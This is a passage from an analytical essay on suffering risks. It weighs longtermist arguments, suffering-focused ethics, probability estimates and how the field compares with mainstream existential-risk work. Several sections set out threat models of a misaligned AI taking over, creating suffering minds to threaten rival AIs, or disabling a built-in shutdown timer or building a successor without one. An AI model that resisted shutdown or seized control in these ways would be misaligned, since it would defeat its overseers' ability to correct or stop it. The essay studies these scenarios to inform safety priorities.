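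Suffering risks are the worst in scope and severity by Daniel's definition, but the argument for giving them priority leaves out their probability, their tractability (how much any effort could reduce them) and their neglectedness (how little other people are doing about them). Suppose one project cuts the chance of a disaster with a billion victims by one percentage point, which spares 10 million people in expectation. Another project cuts the chance of a disaster a thousand times as large by one in ten million, which spares 100,000. Working on the smaller disaster is then a hundred times as effective.

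DiGiovanni sets out a more careful argument, which he draws from earlier writing by Baumann and Gloor. It has three premises:

1. People ought to focus on influencing the long-term future, because most of the beings who matter morally will live then and because it is feasible to help them predictably.
2. Reducing intense suffering ought to be among the top priorities of anyone with that focus.
3. The most effective way to reduce it is to try to avoid the worst plausible outcomes.

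### Whether anyone can steer the distant future

The first premise is known as longtermism. Many people accept its moral half, that a being's suffering matters no less because it happens in a thousand years. The practical half is harder to defend. Campaigning for strict AI laws might slow down a reckless company, or it might let a more reckless one abroad take the lead. Either result would have further effects, which later events could cancel or reverse. The long-run effects of an act may outweigh its foreseeable ones, and nobody can tell whether those long-run effects will be good or bad overall, a problem philosophers call cluelessness.

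DiGiovanni replies that some states of the world, once entered, last for a very long time. If one such state is more prone to astronomical suffering than another, and people can foresee what makes each more likely, they only need to predict events until the world settles into one of them. AI could create such a state, since a powerful AI would resist changes to its goals. The first AI able to defeat its rivals and prevent human interference might therefore fix the course of events far into the future. Keeping certain goals out of that AI could matter enormously, whatever happened in the following centuries.

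This reply shortens the forecast but doesn't remove the difficulty. A cruel ruler might take over a world under one government, while rival AIs in a divided world might carry out terrible threats. To prefer one of these worlds, a person has to judge how much suffering each would contain over thousands of years. DiGiovanni concedes that it may be very hard to identify which lasting states are worse. He also suggests putting later generations in a better position to act, for instance by spreading a norm against risking immense suffering. That avoids some of the forecasting, but it still requires knowing what would help those generations rather than hinder them.

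DiGiovanni has since developed a more radical form of the objection himself. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), he argues that people face something worse than uncertainty, because calculating an expected value requires a list of possible futures with a probability for each, and many of the futures that matter have never occurred to anyone. He also doubts that intuition can make up for the missing futures precisely enough. He concludes that people who care equally about everyone affected should suspend judgment about which strategies have the better overall consequences. This is different from thinking the strategies equally good, because a small advantage would break an exact tie but may not be enough to resolve suspended judgment.

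The dispute is unresolved. Tremlett and Aldred (2026), in *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, offered $7,000 in prizes for responses to DiGiovanni's argument, and up to $50,000 more for an original solution or a decisive critique. The EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, followed with *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) in August. An obvious difficulty for DiGiovanni is where to draw the line, since people are also unaware of most consequences of ordinary decisions, yet sometimes still seem justified in trusting their best guess. *Cluelessness*, a summary of the argument, also considers whether cautious steps, such as saving money until the situation is clearer, might be exempt from the argument.

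The argument from unawareness also applies to other long-term causes, so it gives no reason to prefer them to suffering risks. *Cluelessness* mentions attempts to show that reducing existential risk escapes the problem, but says this claim needs a much more careful defence. For now, the practical half of the first premise depends on a contested judgement that some lasting states are recognisably worse than others.

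### Thorstad's challenge to astronomical stakes

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad raises a different objection to longtermist reasoning. Many people believe both that existential risk is high and that reducing it has astronomical value, but he argues that the first belief undermines the second.

His simplest model, which he takes from the philosopher Toby Ord, gives every century of human existence the same value, *v*, and every century the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then

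*v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

If the risk is 20% per century, humanity probably won't last long, so the future is worth only four centuries. If the risk is 0.1% per century, the future is worth 999 centuries.

If someone reduces this century's risk by a fraction *f* of its present level, the chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Survival is worth *v*/*r*, the value of this century plus the expected value of the future after it, so the gain is *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*. Even removing this century's risk entirely would be worth no more than one century of human life, because the same risk returns in the next.

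Thorstad then lets the value of each century grow. If it grows with the square of the number of centuries from now, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth 49,950 times the present century when the risk is 0.2%, but only 4.5 times when the risk is 20%. Reducing risk is still worth less when the risk is high. He thinks the best way to avoid this result is to suppose that humanity is in a "time of perils", after which the risk will be very low. If every century has the same value, and the risk is 20% for two centuries and 0.1% from then on, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, the same reduction is worth only about 0.4 centuries. Thorstad considers the evidence for a time of perils weak.

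These results don't apply directly to suffering risks, because the models assume that every existential catastrophe is an extinction, after which nothing good or bad happens. In a note, Thorstad sets other catastrophes aside and says that many natural ways of including them would not make reducing existential risk more important. But a lasting hell would have negative value in every century, so preventing it could be worth far more than the happy centuries lost to extinction.

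The form of his reasoning does carry over. A hell with a 20% chance of ending in any given century would last five centuries on average, while one with a 0.1% chance would last a thousand centuries. The danger might also keep returning. If humanity had a 1% chance of entering a permanent hell every century, and its history could end no other way, the hell would eventually come, and preventing it this century would only postpone it. To claim astronomical stakes, advocates of work on suffering risks need their own time of perils, a period that people can influence and in which the danger is concentrated. They try to supply one with the idea that early AI will lock in the future, but this idea is as speculative as the version Thorstad criticises.

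*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that if the leading arguments for existential risk from AI are weak, so is the case for longtermism, and working on problems such as poverty and climate change becomes relatively more attractive. Those doubts would also apply to scenarios in which a misaligned AI takes over and creates suffering minds, but less to scenarios in which people themselves neglect digital workers or spread wild animals.

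### How much weight suffering deserves

Nearly everyone agrees that suffering is bad. The second premise is the stronger claim that preventing intense suffering should rank among the highest priorities. Its main support is suffering-focused ethics, a family of views that differ in how they compare suffering with happiness.

Suppose pressing a button would create a million people with happy lives and one person whose life is nothing but agony. On a weighted view, suffering counts for more than happiness by some factor, so whether pressing it is wrong depends on whether a million happy lives are enough to outweigh the agony. On a lexical view, no amount of happiness can make up for the most intense suffering, so pressing the button is wrong however many happy people it creates. The Asymmetry is the principle that adding a miserable life is bad while adding a happy one is at best neutral, so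 it also counts against pressing the button. It applies only to creating new lives, so someone who accepts it can still think that making existing people happier is as important as relieving their pain.

Classical utilitarians, who count happiness and suffering equally, would press the button. They object that a lexical view would require sacrificing a flourishing civilisation to prevent one case of agony. The lexical view also needs a line between suffering that happiness can outweigh and suffering that it can't, although pain increases in severity with no obvious break. Suffering-focused writers find the utilitarian position equally hard to accept, because it allows someone to be tortured so that extra happy people can exist, even though those people would have missed nothing by never existing. Neither side has an answer that convinces the other.

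DiGiovanni therefore also appeals to people who are undecided. If several moral views are plausible, the best choice may be the one that most of them support, even if none ranks it first. These views differ on what makes a future good, but all of them imply that vast suffering should be avoided. Althaus and Gloor imagine a moral parliament in which each view gets votes in proportion to how plausible a person finds it. They expect the reduction of suffering to win many votes and therefore a substantial share of resources.

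The appeal to moral uncertainty is weaker than it first seems. The members of this parliament may all dislike suffering and still disagree about how much to spend on preventing it. A classical utilitarian who expects a wonderful future could support a small budget for suffering risks and want everything else to go towards survival. Option value, the value of keeping choices open, is another argument for prioritising survival. If humanity survives, it can reflect on ethics for centuries and then act on what it learns. DiGiovanni answers that human values would no longer guide events in many of the futures with astronomical suffering, just as after extinction, so both dangers threaten the chance to reflect. This seems right for a takeover by a misaligned AI, but it does not show which danger is easier to reduce.

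### The exchange-rate test

Normative exchange rates between happiness and suffering make the dispute more precise. Althaus and Gloor state that, by a person's values, making humanity more likely to survive is good only if the expected ratio of future happiness to future suffering exceeds that person's exchange rate.

Two people can agree about every fact and still disagree about whether survival is good in expectation, because they use different exchange rates between suffering and happiness. For example, a future might hold 100 units of expected happiness and one unit of expected suffering. Someone with an exchange rate of 10 subtracts 10 from 100 and gets +90, so survival is good in expectation. Someone with an exchange rate of 1,000 gets −900, so survival is bad in expectation.

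Some prominent effective altruists privately estimated the ratio at 1,000,000 to 1. If they were right, survival would be good in expectation even for someone with an exchange rate of 1,000. Althaus and Gloor consider the estimate far too high. They argue that such a lopsided forecast would require enormous evidence, and that people tend to be too optimistic and to avoid thinking about horrible possibilities. Researchers who spend their careers imagining disasters could have the opposite bias.

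Yet they concede that the ratio is probably above one, "and plausibly quite a bit larger than that", if extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally. A classical utilitarian who accepts their forecast should therefore still welcome humanity's survival. They add that the median future is less likely to be good, because a few improbable futures contain most of the expected happiness. For example, suppose one future in a hundred contains 10,000 units of happiness and no suffering, and each of the other 99 contains one unit of suffering and no happiness. The expected ratio is about 100 to 1, even though 99% of the futures are bad.

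Any such ratio also depends on how a person measures happiness against suffering. Neither has a natural unit, so Althaus and Gloor call ratio estimates meaningless unless the forecaster specifies how the two compare.

Passing the test doesn't determine what to work on, even for people who welcome survival. In the same illustrative future, the person with an exchange rate of 10 values the whole future at 90 and the removal of all its suffering at 10. To that person, a project that makes the future 1% more likely, relative to its present chance, is worth 0.9, and a project that removes 1% of the expected suffering is worth 0.1. The second project would have to remove more than 9% of the expected suffering to be the better choice. At an exchange rate of 50, the two 1% projects are equally valuable, because the future and the removal of its suffering are each worth 50. People with moderate values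 can therefore give suffering risks priority, but only if reducing them is much easier than making survival more likely.

### Risks imposed without consent

Knutsson reaches a related conclusion without adding up happiness and suffering. His 2025 article in the *Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies* draws on the ethics of risk, the study of when it is acceptable to expose others to danger. On this approach, imposing a risk needs a justification even if no one is harmed, as when a drunk driver gets home without hitting anyone.

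A risk is harder to justify when the possible harm is great, when the person in danger has not consented, or when someone else stands to benefit, especially the person who makes the decision. A hermit with no family who swims in a dangerous lake does little wrong, because he alone bears the risk and enjoys the swim. Risking another person's life to get rich is much worse.

Knutsson gives particular attention to "pure benefits", which do not reduce anything bad. Suppose you are driving an injured stranger to hospital to save them from chronic pain. It seems right to drive a little less carefully than usual, even though this slightly increases the danger to pedestrians. It would be wrong to drive that way only to make somebody's pleasure more intense.

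Knutsson then applies these ideas to plans for settling space and creating enormous numbers of happy beings. He argues that the harm at stake is extreme, since future technology might make suffering more intense as well as more widespread, and that future beings cannot consent. The happiness of newly created people is a pure benefit, because nobody would have been worse off without it. The good and bad futures would also contain different individuals, so the victims of a bad future would never have had a chance at the happiness of a good one. Knutsson compares pursuing these plans for an impersonal aim, such as scientific progress or a flourishing civilisation, to accepting the misery of innocent people for national glory.

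He doesn't regard the absence of future happiness as a disaster, and he sees nothing wrong with a lifeless planet staying lifeless. He considers extinction through mass death worse than other mass deaths only insofar as more people die. He concludes that people should generally try to prevent extinction or create future value only in ways that don't increase the risk of severe suffering on a large scale.

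Efforts to reduce suffering risks do well by these standards because they usually do not involve creating new beings or endangering anyone for a pure benefit. Knutsson expects the main objection to be that the same effort could do more good elsewhere. The obvious alternative is to address what he calls personal disasters, such as serious illness or bereavement. Relieving an older person's chronic joint pain, for example, prevents suffering and creates little danger for anyone else. He accepts a strong focus on suffering risks but also wants significant resources to go to people and animals who are suffering now.

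Some measures might do both. He proposes helping the victims of wars of aggression in ways that also make them better able to defend themselves, which would relieve suffering now and might discourage later wars. He thinks conflict may be the most prominent risk factor for astronomical suffering. He also recommends moral improvement. Compassion would lead people to notice suffering and give it weight, and caution would make them less willing to gamble. People who were content with a good enough life might feel less need to create ever more beings and pleasure.

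Knutsson's argument does not require an exchange rate or a forecast of how happy the future will be. But his conditions are so demanding that they also count against ordinary parenthood, since no child can consent to being born and every child risks a terrible life. Knutsson himself describes not creating beings as an exceptionally effective way to spare them disaster. Many people will take the implication for parenthood as a reason to reject the principle rather than to have fewer children. People who think creating happy lives is very important will also deny that pure benefits count for so little.

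Even if his reasoning is correct, it supports limiting the risks people may take more than it supports choosing one cause over another. A doctor who spends her life treating joint pain and never thinks about the distant future violates none of his conditions. To show that she should work on suffering risks instead, we would still need to know how likely they are and how much her work could reduce them.

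### Whether to aim at the worst outcomes

The third premise is that making the worst futures less likely is a better way to reduce long-run suffering than trying to abolish its familiar sources, such as disease, poverty and factory farming. DiGiovanni bases this on two assumptions. The first is that a fairly small set of factors, which people can influence today, accounts for much of the expected suffering. The second is that turning the worst futures into typical ones would prevent many times more suffering than removing all suffering from typical ones.

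To see how this could be true, suppose that 99 futures in 100 contain one unit of suffering and the other contains a million. Abolishing all suffering in the 99 typical futures would prevent 0.99 units in expectation. Reducing the chance of the terrible future by a tenth, from 1% to 0.9%, would prevent about 1,000. But this result depends on the invented figures for the terrible future's probability and its amount of suffering. If its probability were one in a billion, reducing it by a tenth would prevent only 0.0001 units, and abolishing ordinary suffering would be the far better aim.

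DiGiovanni gives reasons to think the real situation is closer to the first case. Health and life satisfaction have improved over time, and future people may cure diseases and replace farmed meat without help from the present generation. Things could also get much worse, since, as far as anyone knows, no civilisation has yet filled space with minds. On the other hand, people have direct evidence of disease and factory farming, and none of astronomical suffering. If future suffering has many unrelated causes, as mental illness may have, there may be no single event whose prevention would avert most of it.

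Althaus and Gloor also argue that avoiding hells is easier than reaching utopias. Creating vast happiness without vast suffering requires getting many things right at once, which they compare to hitting a bull's-eye. Avoiding whole classes of terrible outcomes might take much less control. They add that human values are complex, so there are probably fewer ways to arrange matter into something people would value highly than into something that suffers.

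Avoiding hell requires less than reaching utopia, since an empty universe would do. But priority should depend on how much a given effort changes the odds. Many people are aiming at a good future and hardly anyone is aiming at a hell, so a good future might be more likely than a hell even if it is a smaller target. If hells are easy to avoid because they are unlikely anyway, extra work on avoiding them achieves little.

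DiGiovanni's best example comes from AI safety. Ensuring that a superintelligence never wants to disempower humanity is very hard, but preventing it from causing astronomical suffering might require solving only part of that problem, such as steering it away from spite, even if only roughly. He adds the condition that these smaller problems must be difficult or obscure enough that other researchers won't solve them anyway. The idea is plausible, but nobody has tested either kind of control on a superintelligence.

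Another argument is that suffering risks are neglected. When few people work on a problem, the easiest ways to reduce it are probably still available. Althaus and Gloor wrote that the Center on Long-Term Risk was the only organisation that made suffering risks its main focus. However, DiGiovanni points out that a cause can look more neglected than it is. For example, reducing political polarisation may make suffering risks less likely, and many people already work on that for other reasons.

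### How likely suffering risks are

These comparisons all depend on probability. Althaus and Gloor accept that each route to astronomical suffering may be unlikely, but reply that there are many routes and only one has to occur. The Center for Reducing Suffering makes the same argument and concludes that the probability, even if low, is not low enough to ignore.

If ten independent routes each have a 1% chance of happening, the chance that none happens is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90.4%. The chance that at least one happens is therefore about 9.6%, nearly ten times the chance of any single route. Althaus and Gloor cite psychological research suggesting that people underestimate such combined probabilities, and may even judge "at least one of these" to be less likely than a particular item on the list.

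But the routes are not independent. Most of them require digital minds that can suffer, someone with enormous computing power, and everyone else failing to intervene. If one of these shared conditions is missing, many routes become impossible at once. In the following table, each of the ten routes has a 1% chance overall in every row, and the rows differ only in how the routes are connected.

| How the ten routes are connected | Chance that at least one happens |
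|---|---|
| They are independent | 9.6% |
| All need a condition with a 5% chance, and each then has a 20% chance | 4.5% |
| All need a condition with a 2% chance, and each then has a 50% chance | 2.0% |
| They all happen together or not at all | 1.0% |

The total depends even more on the inputs than on the correlation between routes. With ten independent routes, a 5% chance for each gives a total of about 40%, while a 0.01% chance for each gives about 0.1%. Nobody has data that would favour one of these figures over the other. Writers also choose how many routes to count. Splitting a 1% scenario into two and giving each part the original 1% almost doubles its contribution without any new evidence. Each route also requires several steps. If a scenario needs three things to go wrong, and each has a 20% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the scenario has only a 0.8% chance.

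The argument from disjunction also conflicts with the third premise, that suffering risks are tractable. If there are ten independent routes, completely blocking one lowers the total only from 9.6% to 8.6%. If most of the routes depend on a single condition, preventing it would remove most of the danger, but then there is less reason to think that the total is much higher than the chance of that condition.

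The argument shows that a low probability for every scenario on a list doesn't imply a negligible probability for the whole category. It doesn't establish whether the total is 10% or one in a million.

Daniel claimed that suffering risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI. He argued that they require superintelligence and artificial sentience, and that people who worry about AI already take both seriously. Anyone who worries about extinction from AI but not about suffering should therefore explain the difference.

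Two outcomes can depend on the same technologies and still have very different probabilities. Even if both technologies arrive, an AI that wipes out humanity may have no use for minds that suffer. Suppose there is a 50% chance that digital minds can suffer and, if they can, a 10% chance that an AI that took over would create astronomical numbers of minds that do. A takeover would then have only a 5% chance of leading to suffering on that scale. These figures are also invented, and they leave out suffering that occurs without an AI takeover.

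DiGiovanni, writing six years later for the same organisation, says that "the worst s-risks seem much less likely" than risks such as human extinction. His reasons include the lack of direct evidence and the fact that most intelligent agents would have aims other than causing suffering. This does not strictly contradict Daniel, who was speaking about suffering risks in general. A future in which a small fraction of minds suffer might be fairly likely even if one made up mostly of torment is extremely unlikely. But the most extreme futures may account for much of the expected suffering, and a low probability weakens the case for giving them priority.

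Later sources do little to narrow the range. In the online discussion *How likely are s-risks*, someone asks whether AI safety researchers have any sense of the odds. One commenter replies that there is no consensus and that a common attitude is that suffering risks are very unlikely compared with either extinction or successful alignment. The commenter gives no figure but thinks newer scenarios have become more plausible, particularly an obedient superintelligence controlled by a sadist.

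The closest thing to a numerical forecast is a survey reported in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). Researchers asked experts to imagine that machine learning produces the first digital mind by 2040, and to predict the overall welfare of all digital minds ten years later. On a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), with 4 as roughly neutral, the median answer was 5 and the mean was 4.4. Twenty per cent of the experts expected overall welfare to be negative.

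That 20% is the share of experts whose forecast was negative, not an estimate of the probability of a suffering risk. The forecast covers only the first decade, when the number of digital minds might still be far from astronomical. A positive balance wouldn't rule out a suffering risk either, as Althaus and Gloor's example of a mostly happy future shows.

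## How the analysis differs from mainstream work on existential risk

Most people who work on existential risk want to ensure that humanity has a long future, while people who work on suffering risks care more about what that future would contain. Both groups think the distant future matters and that powerful AI could shape it, but they disagree about which outcomes are worst, and so about some of the work people should do now.

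### Maxipok and lost potential

In 2013, Bostrom turned the mainstream position into a rule he called maxipok. Under this rule, anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humankind should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

His argument starts from the number of people who might still live. If Earth remains habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, and each of them lives for about a century, there is room for 10^16 more lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point then saves, in expectation,

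10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8 lives

That is a hundred times as many as a project certain to save a million people would save. Bostrom's estimates for a future with space colonies and digital minds are vastly larger, so even smaller reductions in risk look worthwhile.

In his calculation, Bostrom assumes, for simplicity, that people's lives usually have significant positive value and that this value adds up. If the average future life were bad, the same calculation would count against survival. Maxipok therefore depends on a forecast of how good the future will be, as well as how large.

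Bostrom offers maxipok as a rule of thumb and distinguishes it from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome. He argues that because we can't eliminate the risk of extinction, following maximin would mean acting as if extinction were imminent. People who focus on suffering risks don't follow maximin either, because they weigh the worst outcomes by their probability.

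Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* is another standard source for the mainstream view. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), cites both Ord and Bostrom when it describes existential risks as threats that could leave humanity unable ever to recover its full potential. That potential includes what civilisation might achieve morally and culturally as well as technologically.

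Because Bostrom emphasises humanity's potential, he also counts it as an existential catastrophe if humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, which is roughly the greatest control over nature that is feasible. Someone mainly concerned with suffering might find such a future fairly reassuring, because a civilisation that never settles space or builds enormous computers cannot spread suffering across galaxies.

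### From lost potential to extinction and loss of control

These accounts cover much more than extinction, but Bostrom noted in 2013 that most discussion had focused "exclusively" on it. In 2016, Althaus and Gloor, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, gave the example of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which described its subject as "human extinction-level risks". Loss of control to AI has since become a second focus. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) describes one prevailing approach as trying to avoid "roughly zero-value futures" by reducing the risk of extinction or takeover by misaligned AI. People who worry about suffering risks would dispute the word "zero", because they think a takeover could lead to a future far worse than an empty one.

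One principled reason for paying little attention to differences among the futures in which humanity survives is Bostrom's suggestion that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible course over time. If he is right, getting through the dangerous period is almost all that matters. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls the underlying assumption Dichotomy. Under this assumption, almost every future is either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and nothing people do can produce one in between.

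Forethought rejects Dichotomy, partly because several groups might divide up space and use their shares differently. One group might use its galaxies as well as possible while another wastes its own or fills them with suffering. The future as a whole could then fall anywhere between wonderful and terrible.

In their chapter, a recent survey of AI risk, Grey and Segerie give deception, the concentration of power and the lock-in of values a section each, but cover suffering risks in an "optional note". It follows another optional note on "ikigai risks", in which people live comfortably but lose their sense of purpose because AI does everything better. Grey and Segerie class suffering risks as a special kind of existential risk, and their note mentions digital slavery and careless simulations but not conflict between AIs. They allow that the scenarios may seem like science fiction, but report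 that some researchers think the stakes and the irreversibility justify considering them anyway. One chapter can't show how a whole field treats suffering risks, but this one fits older complaints that they get little attention.

### Ranking four futures

The table illustrates the disagreement using made-up amounts of happiness and intense suffering in four possible futures. The units are chosen so that a classical utilitarian gives one unit of happiness the same weight as one unit of suffering. The suffering-weighted view counts each unit of suffering 20 times. The lexical view prefers the future with the smallest amount of intense suffering and considers happiness only to break ties.

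| Future | Happiness | Intense suffering | Classical utilitarian view | Suffering-weighted view | Lexical view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 3rd (0) | 2nd (0) | 1st |
| Flourishing with little suffering | 100 | 1 | 2nd (+99) | 1st (+80) | 2nd |
| Vast happiness with vast suffering | 1,000 | 100 | 1st (+900) | 3rd (−1,000) | 3rd |
| Dominated by suffering | 10 | 1,000 | 4th (−990) | 4th (−19,990) | 4th |

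All three views rank the future dominated by suffering last. They differ most on the mixed future, which is the best of the four for the classical utilitarian and worse than extinction for the other two. If suffering had a weight of 10 instead of 20, the mixed future would be exactly as good as extinction. The lexical view ranks extinction above flourishing only because the flourishing future contains a unit of intense suffering. If its inhabitants suffered nothing worse than headaches and disappointments, the lexical view would rank flourishing first.

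The first row also simplifies extinction by ignoring the suffering of the people who die and assuming that nothing replaces them. Althaus and Gloor point out that futures without humans could differ enormously in how much suffering they contain. If an AI killed everyone and then ran trillions of programs that suffer, the result would belong in the last row.

Maxipok only separates acceptable outcomes from unacceptable ones. Extinction and a future dominated by suffering are both unacceptable, so it does not rank one above the other. Suppose one policy leaves a 10% chance of extinction, another leaves a 9% chance of a future dominated by suffering, and both otherwise lead to flourishing. Maxipok favours the second policy, because it gives a 91% chance of an acceptable outcome instead of 90%. But by the classical utilitarian's figures in the table, the first policy is worth 89.1 and the second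 only 0.99.

So the case for treating hell differently from extinction does not depend on giving suffering extra weight. Bostrom would probably accept this, since he says one existential catastrophe can be beneficial if it prevents a worse one. But his rule of thumb does not help compare catastrophes with each other.

### Where the recommended work overlaps and where it parts

Building disaster shelters and preventing pandemics are familiar ways to reduce extinction risk. In his 2017 talk for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Daniel argued that, to a first approximation, they make survival more likely without changing what happens afterwards. That is enough for someone who expects the future to be good. Althaus and Gloor suspect that shelters could even make the future worse, because the survivors might rebuild with worse values and more dangerous arms races than today's. This is speculative,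 and survivors might equally become more cautious.

Measures that make the world more stable are easier for both sides to support, since they plausibly improve both humanity's chances of survival and the quality of the future. The same is true of cooperation between AI laboratories. DiGiovanni worries that companies racing each other may skip precautions against unlikely disasters, including extinction and astronomical suffering, because such precautions do not make their products work better on average. Better security and stronger checks within laboratories would also make it harder for a cruel person to seize control of a powerful AI.

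Even within AI safety, some work would help much more with one problem than the other. Daniel's toy example is a superintelligence that shuts itself down by default after 1,000 years. If it killed everyone in its first week, the shutdown would come too late to help. But if it also created suffering minds that it would otherwise have run for a billion years, the shutdown would eliminate 99.9999% of that time. The shutdown would also limit how far the suffering could spread, because the AI could not get more than 1,000 light years from Earth. Bostrom estimates that even an expanding civilisation would take billions of years to reach 1% of the resources ultimately available to it.

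No one knows how to build such a timer, and an AI with long-term plans would have reason to disable it or to create a successor without one. The AI might also cause more suffering in a thousand years than has ever occurred on Earth. Still, the example shows that a safety measure could be extremely valuable for reducing suffering even if it did almost nothing to prevent extinction.

Preventing conflict between AIs could also reduce suffering even if humanity were already gone. A peaceful deal between two misaligned AIs that had taken over might stop them from creating suffering minds to threaten each other. DiGiovanni considers research on cooperation between AIs a more robust way to reduce suffering risks than alignment research. This research also matters to people who want to prevent extinction, since a war between AIs could kill everyone, but they have less reason to care about such a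 war if humans are already gone.

The sharpest disagreement is over space settlement. Bostrom notes that self-sustaining colonies would protect humanity, because a disaster on one planet could no longer kill everyone. For someone worried about suffering, colonies would mean more beings who could suffer and more places where nobody could intervene. Opposing settlement might still be the wrong response, because, as DiGiovanni observes, if other civilisations exist and care less about suffering than humans do, human settlement could reduce total suffering by leaving them less space. Nobody knows whether such civilisations exist or what they value.

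### Whether alignment is necessary or sufficient

Much work on existential risk from AI treats alignment as the central problem. DiGiovanni claims that aligning AI with human intent appears to be neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing suffering risks from AI.

Alignment would not be sufficient to prevent severe suffering if it only meant that every AI does exactly what its owner intends, because the AIs would be only as humane as their owners. A sadistic dictator could order an AI to torture people. Settlers could ask for planets with life on them and give no thought to the animals there. Two governments could each have a loyal AI and still carry out terrible threats against each other.

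"Alignment" can also mean that an AI follows the values people would hold after careful reflection. DiGiovanni doubts that moral deliberation, on its present course, would lead people to avoid causing great suffering to digital minds. But most people dislike suffering, and an AI that understood their values well might find ways to avoid it with little sacrifice. Someone optimistic about moral progress could therefore agree that alignment doesn't guarantee such suffering will be avoided and still expect it to remove most of the risk.

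DiGiovanni's claim that alignment is not necessary to prevent suffering risks relies on his idea of steering an AI roughly away from spite and similar motives without fully aligning it. The claim is also true in a trivial sense, because a misaligned AI might kill everyone and then have no use for minds that feel anything, but in that case only luck would prevent a suffering risk.

Rough steering may be harder than it sounds. If developers cannot get a superintelligence to value human life, it is unclear how they could stop it from creating minds that suffer. A prohibition on creating such minds would work only if the AI could recognise suffering, did not look for loopholes and kept the prohibition as it improved itself. Meeting these conditions involves many of the same problems as alignment. The most defensible version of DiGiovanni's claim is therefore that full alignment is unnecessary.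 Partial control of an AI's goals may still be essential, unless people avoid building such systems at all.

Neither half of the claim shows whether more alignment research would help today, because partial progress could turn complete failures into near misses. Suppose the chance of causing astronomical suffering is 2% for an AI with alien goals, 10% for a near miss, and 1% for an aligned AI. The following table shows how the total risk depends on which kind of AI people build.

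| Scenario | Alien goals | Near miss | Aligned | Total suffering risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the research | 60% | 5% | 35% | 2.05% |
| Research also produces near misses | 50% | 10% | 40% | 2.40% |
| Research produces only successes | 50% | 5% | 45% | 1.95% |

In the second row, alignment is more likely to succeed, but the suffering risk is also higher. The percentages are made up, and nobody knows the real ones. DiGiovanni has doubts about alignment research, but he does not claim that it increases suffering risks overall, and he thinks that solving the technical problem would give people a better chance to deliberate about how to settle space.

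### The charge that the view favours extinction

If a view ranks extinction above a flourishing future that contains a single unit of intense suffering, many people will see that as a reason to reject the view. They may also fear that someone will act on the view.

Althaus and Gloor set out the reasoning behind this charge. They compare reducing extinction risk to buying lottery tickets for possible futures. A tiny number of tickets lead to a future almost anyone would call a utopia. Other good tickets bring vast happiness and some serious suffering, and the worst bring suffering on an unprecedented scale. For someone with a high enough exchange rate, every additional ticket makes things worse in expectation.

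Views that were not designed to prioritize suffering can lead to the same conclusion. Forethought considers the idea that goodness has an upper limit, so that a peaceful world of a hundred billion happy people is already close to the best possible. Suffering does not seem to have such a limit, since having ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. Roughly 10^22 star systems are within reach, and filling them all with torment would be more than 10^22 times as bad as the best future is good. If the chance of this is greater than about one in 10^22, survival is bad in expectation. Forethought uses the example to show that an upper limit on value would not support maxipok.

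Believing that extinction would be the better outcome does not commit anyone to causing it. Most people think it is wrong to kill someone to produce a better overall outcome, and Knutsson's objections to imposing danger without consent would apply here too. An attempt could also easily backfire, because a catastrophe that fell short of extinction might leave the kind of damaged, suspicious world that Althaus and Gloor worry about when they discuss shelters.

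Althaus and Gloor themselves reply with a call for moral cooperation. They urge people who work on suffering risks to compromise with those who want humanity to flourish in space, partly because other people's values can be legitimate and partly because both sides would benefit. DiGiovanni illustrates the benefit with two groups that lobby governments, one for space exploration and one against it. If their efforts cancel out, both have wasted their money. They could instead agree to support space settlement with strict protections for any beings it creates, which might give each group more of what it wants.

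Cooperation is an especially good strategy for a small minority because it would probably lose an open contest. But this strategic reason to cooperate does not show that extinction would be bad. Someone powerful enough to ignore everyone else would need another reason not to seek extinction, such as respect for the people who would die.

Another reply appeals to the option value of survival. Bostrom suggests in a note that humanity should ideally acquire the means to end its own existence, in case long and careful deliberation favoured doing so, which he considers unlikely. Because extinction is irreversible and a surviving civilisation could still choose it later, even someone who suspects that extinction would be better has a reason to wait. Althaus and Gloor accept that moral uncertainty can lead people strongly concerned about suffering to welcome some efforts to keep humanity's options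 open.

However, things other than a takeover by a misaligned AI could also prevent people from acting on such deliberation. DiGiovanni points out that settlers who spread through space before agreeing on their values would soon be too far apart to coordinate. Bostrom himself says that a good outcome requires greater wisdom and better coordination as well as better technology, and that acquiring some technologies too early could doom a civilisation. Survival without greater wisdom and better coordination might lead to a permanent hell, which would be as inescapable as extinction. Option value is thus a better argument for a careful transition to advanced technology than for survival alone.

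Improving the futures that do happen may also be a much better way to reduce suffering than making extinction more likely. Suppose again that 99 futures in 100 contain one unit of suffering and the other contains a million, for an expected total of about 10,000 units. If the chance of survival fell by 1% across all of them, expected suffering would fall by about 100 units. Reducing the chance of the terrible future from 1% to 0.99% would have the same effect, and halving it would prevent about 5,000 units. Hardly anyone would object to that, whereas almost everyone would oppose raising the risk of extinction. The comparison assumes that people can identify what leads to the terrible future and do something about it.

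Together, these replies give people with suffering-focused values good practical reasons not to seek extinction. They do not change how those values rank the outcomes, so they will not satisfy a critic who objects to the ranking itself.

### Improving the futures that survive

Some recent work outside suffering-focused ethics also questions the emphasis on survival. MacAskill's essay series *Better Futures*, published in August 2025, distinguishes between Surviving and Flourishing. MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, approximate the expected value of the future as the product of the two:

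expected value = *S* × *F*

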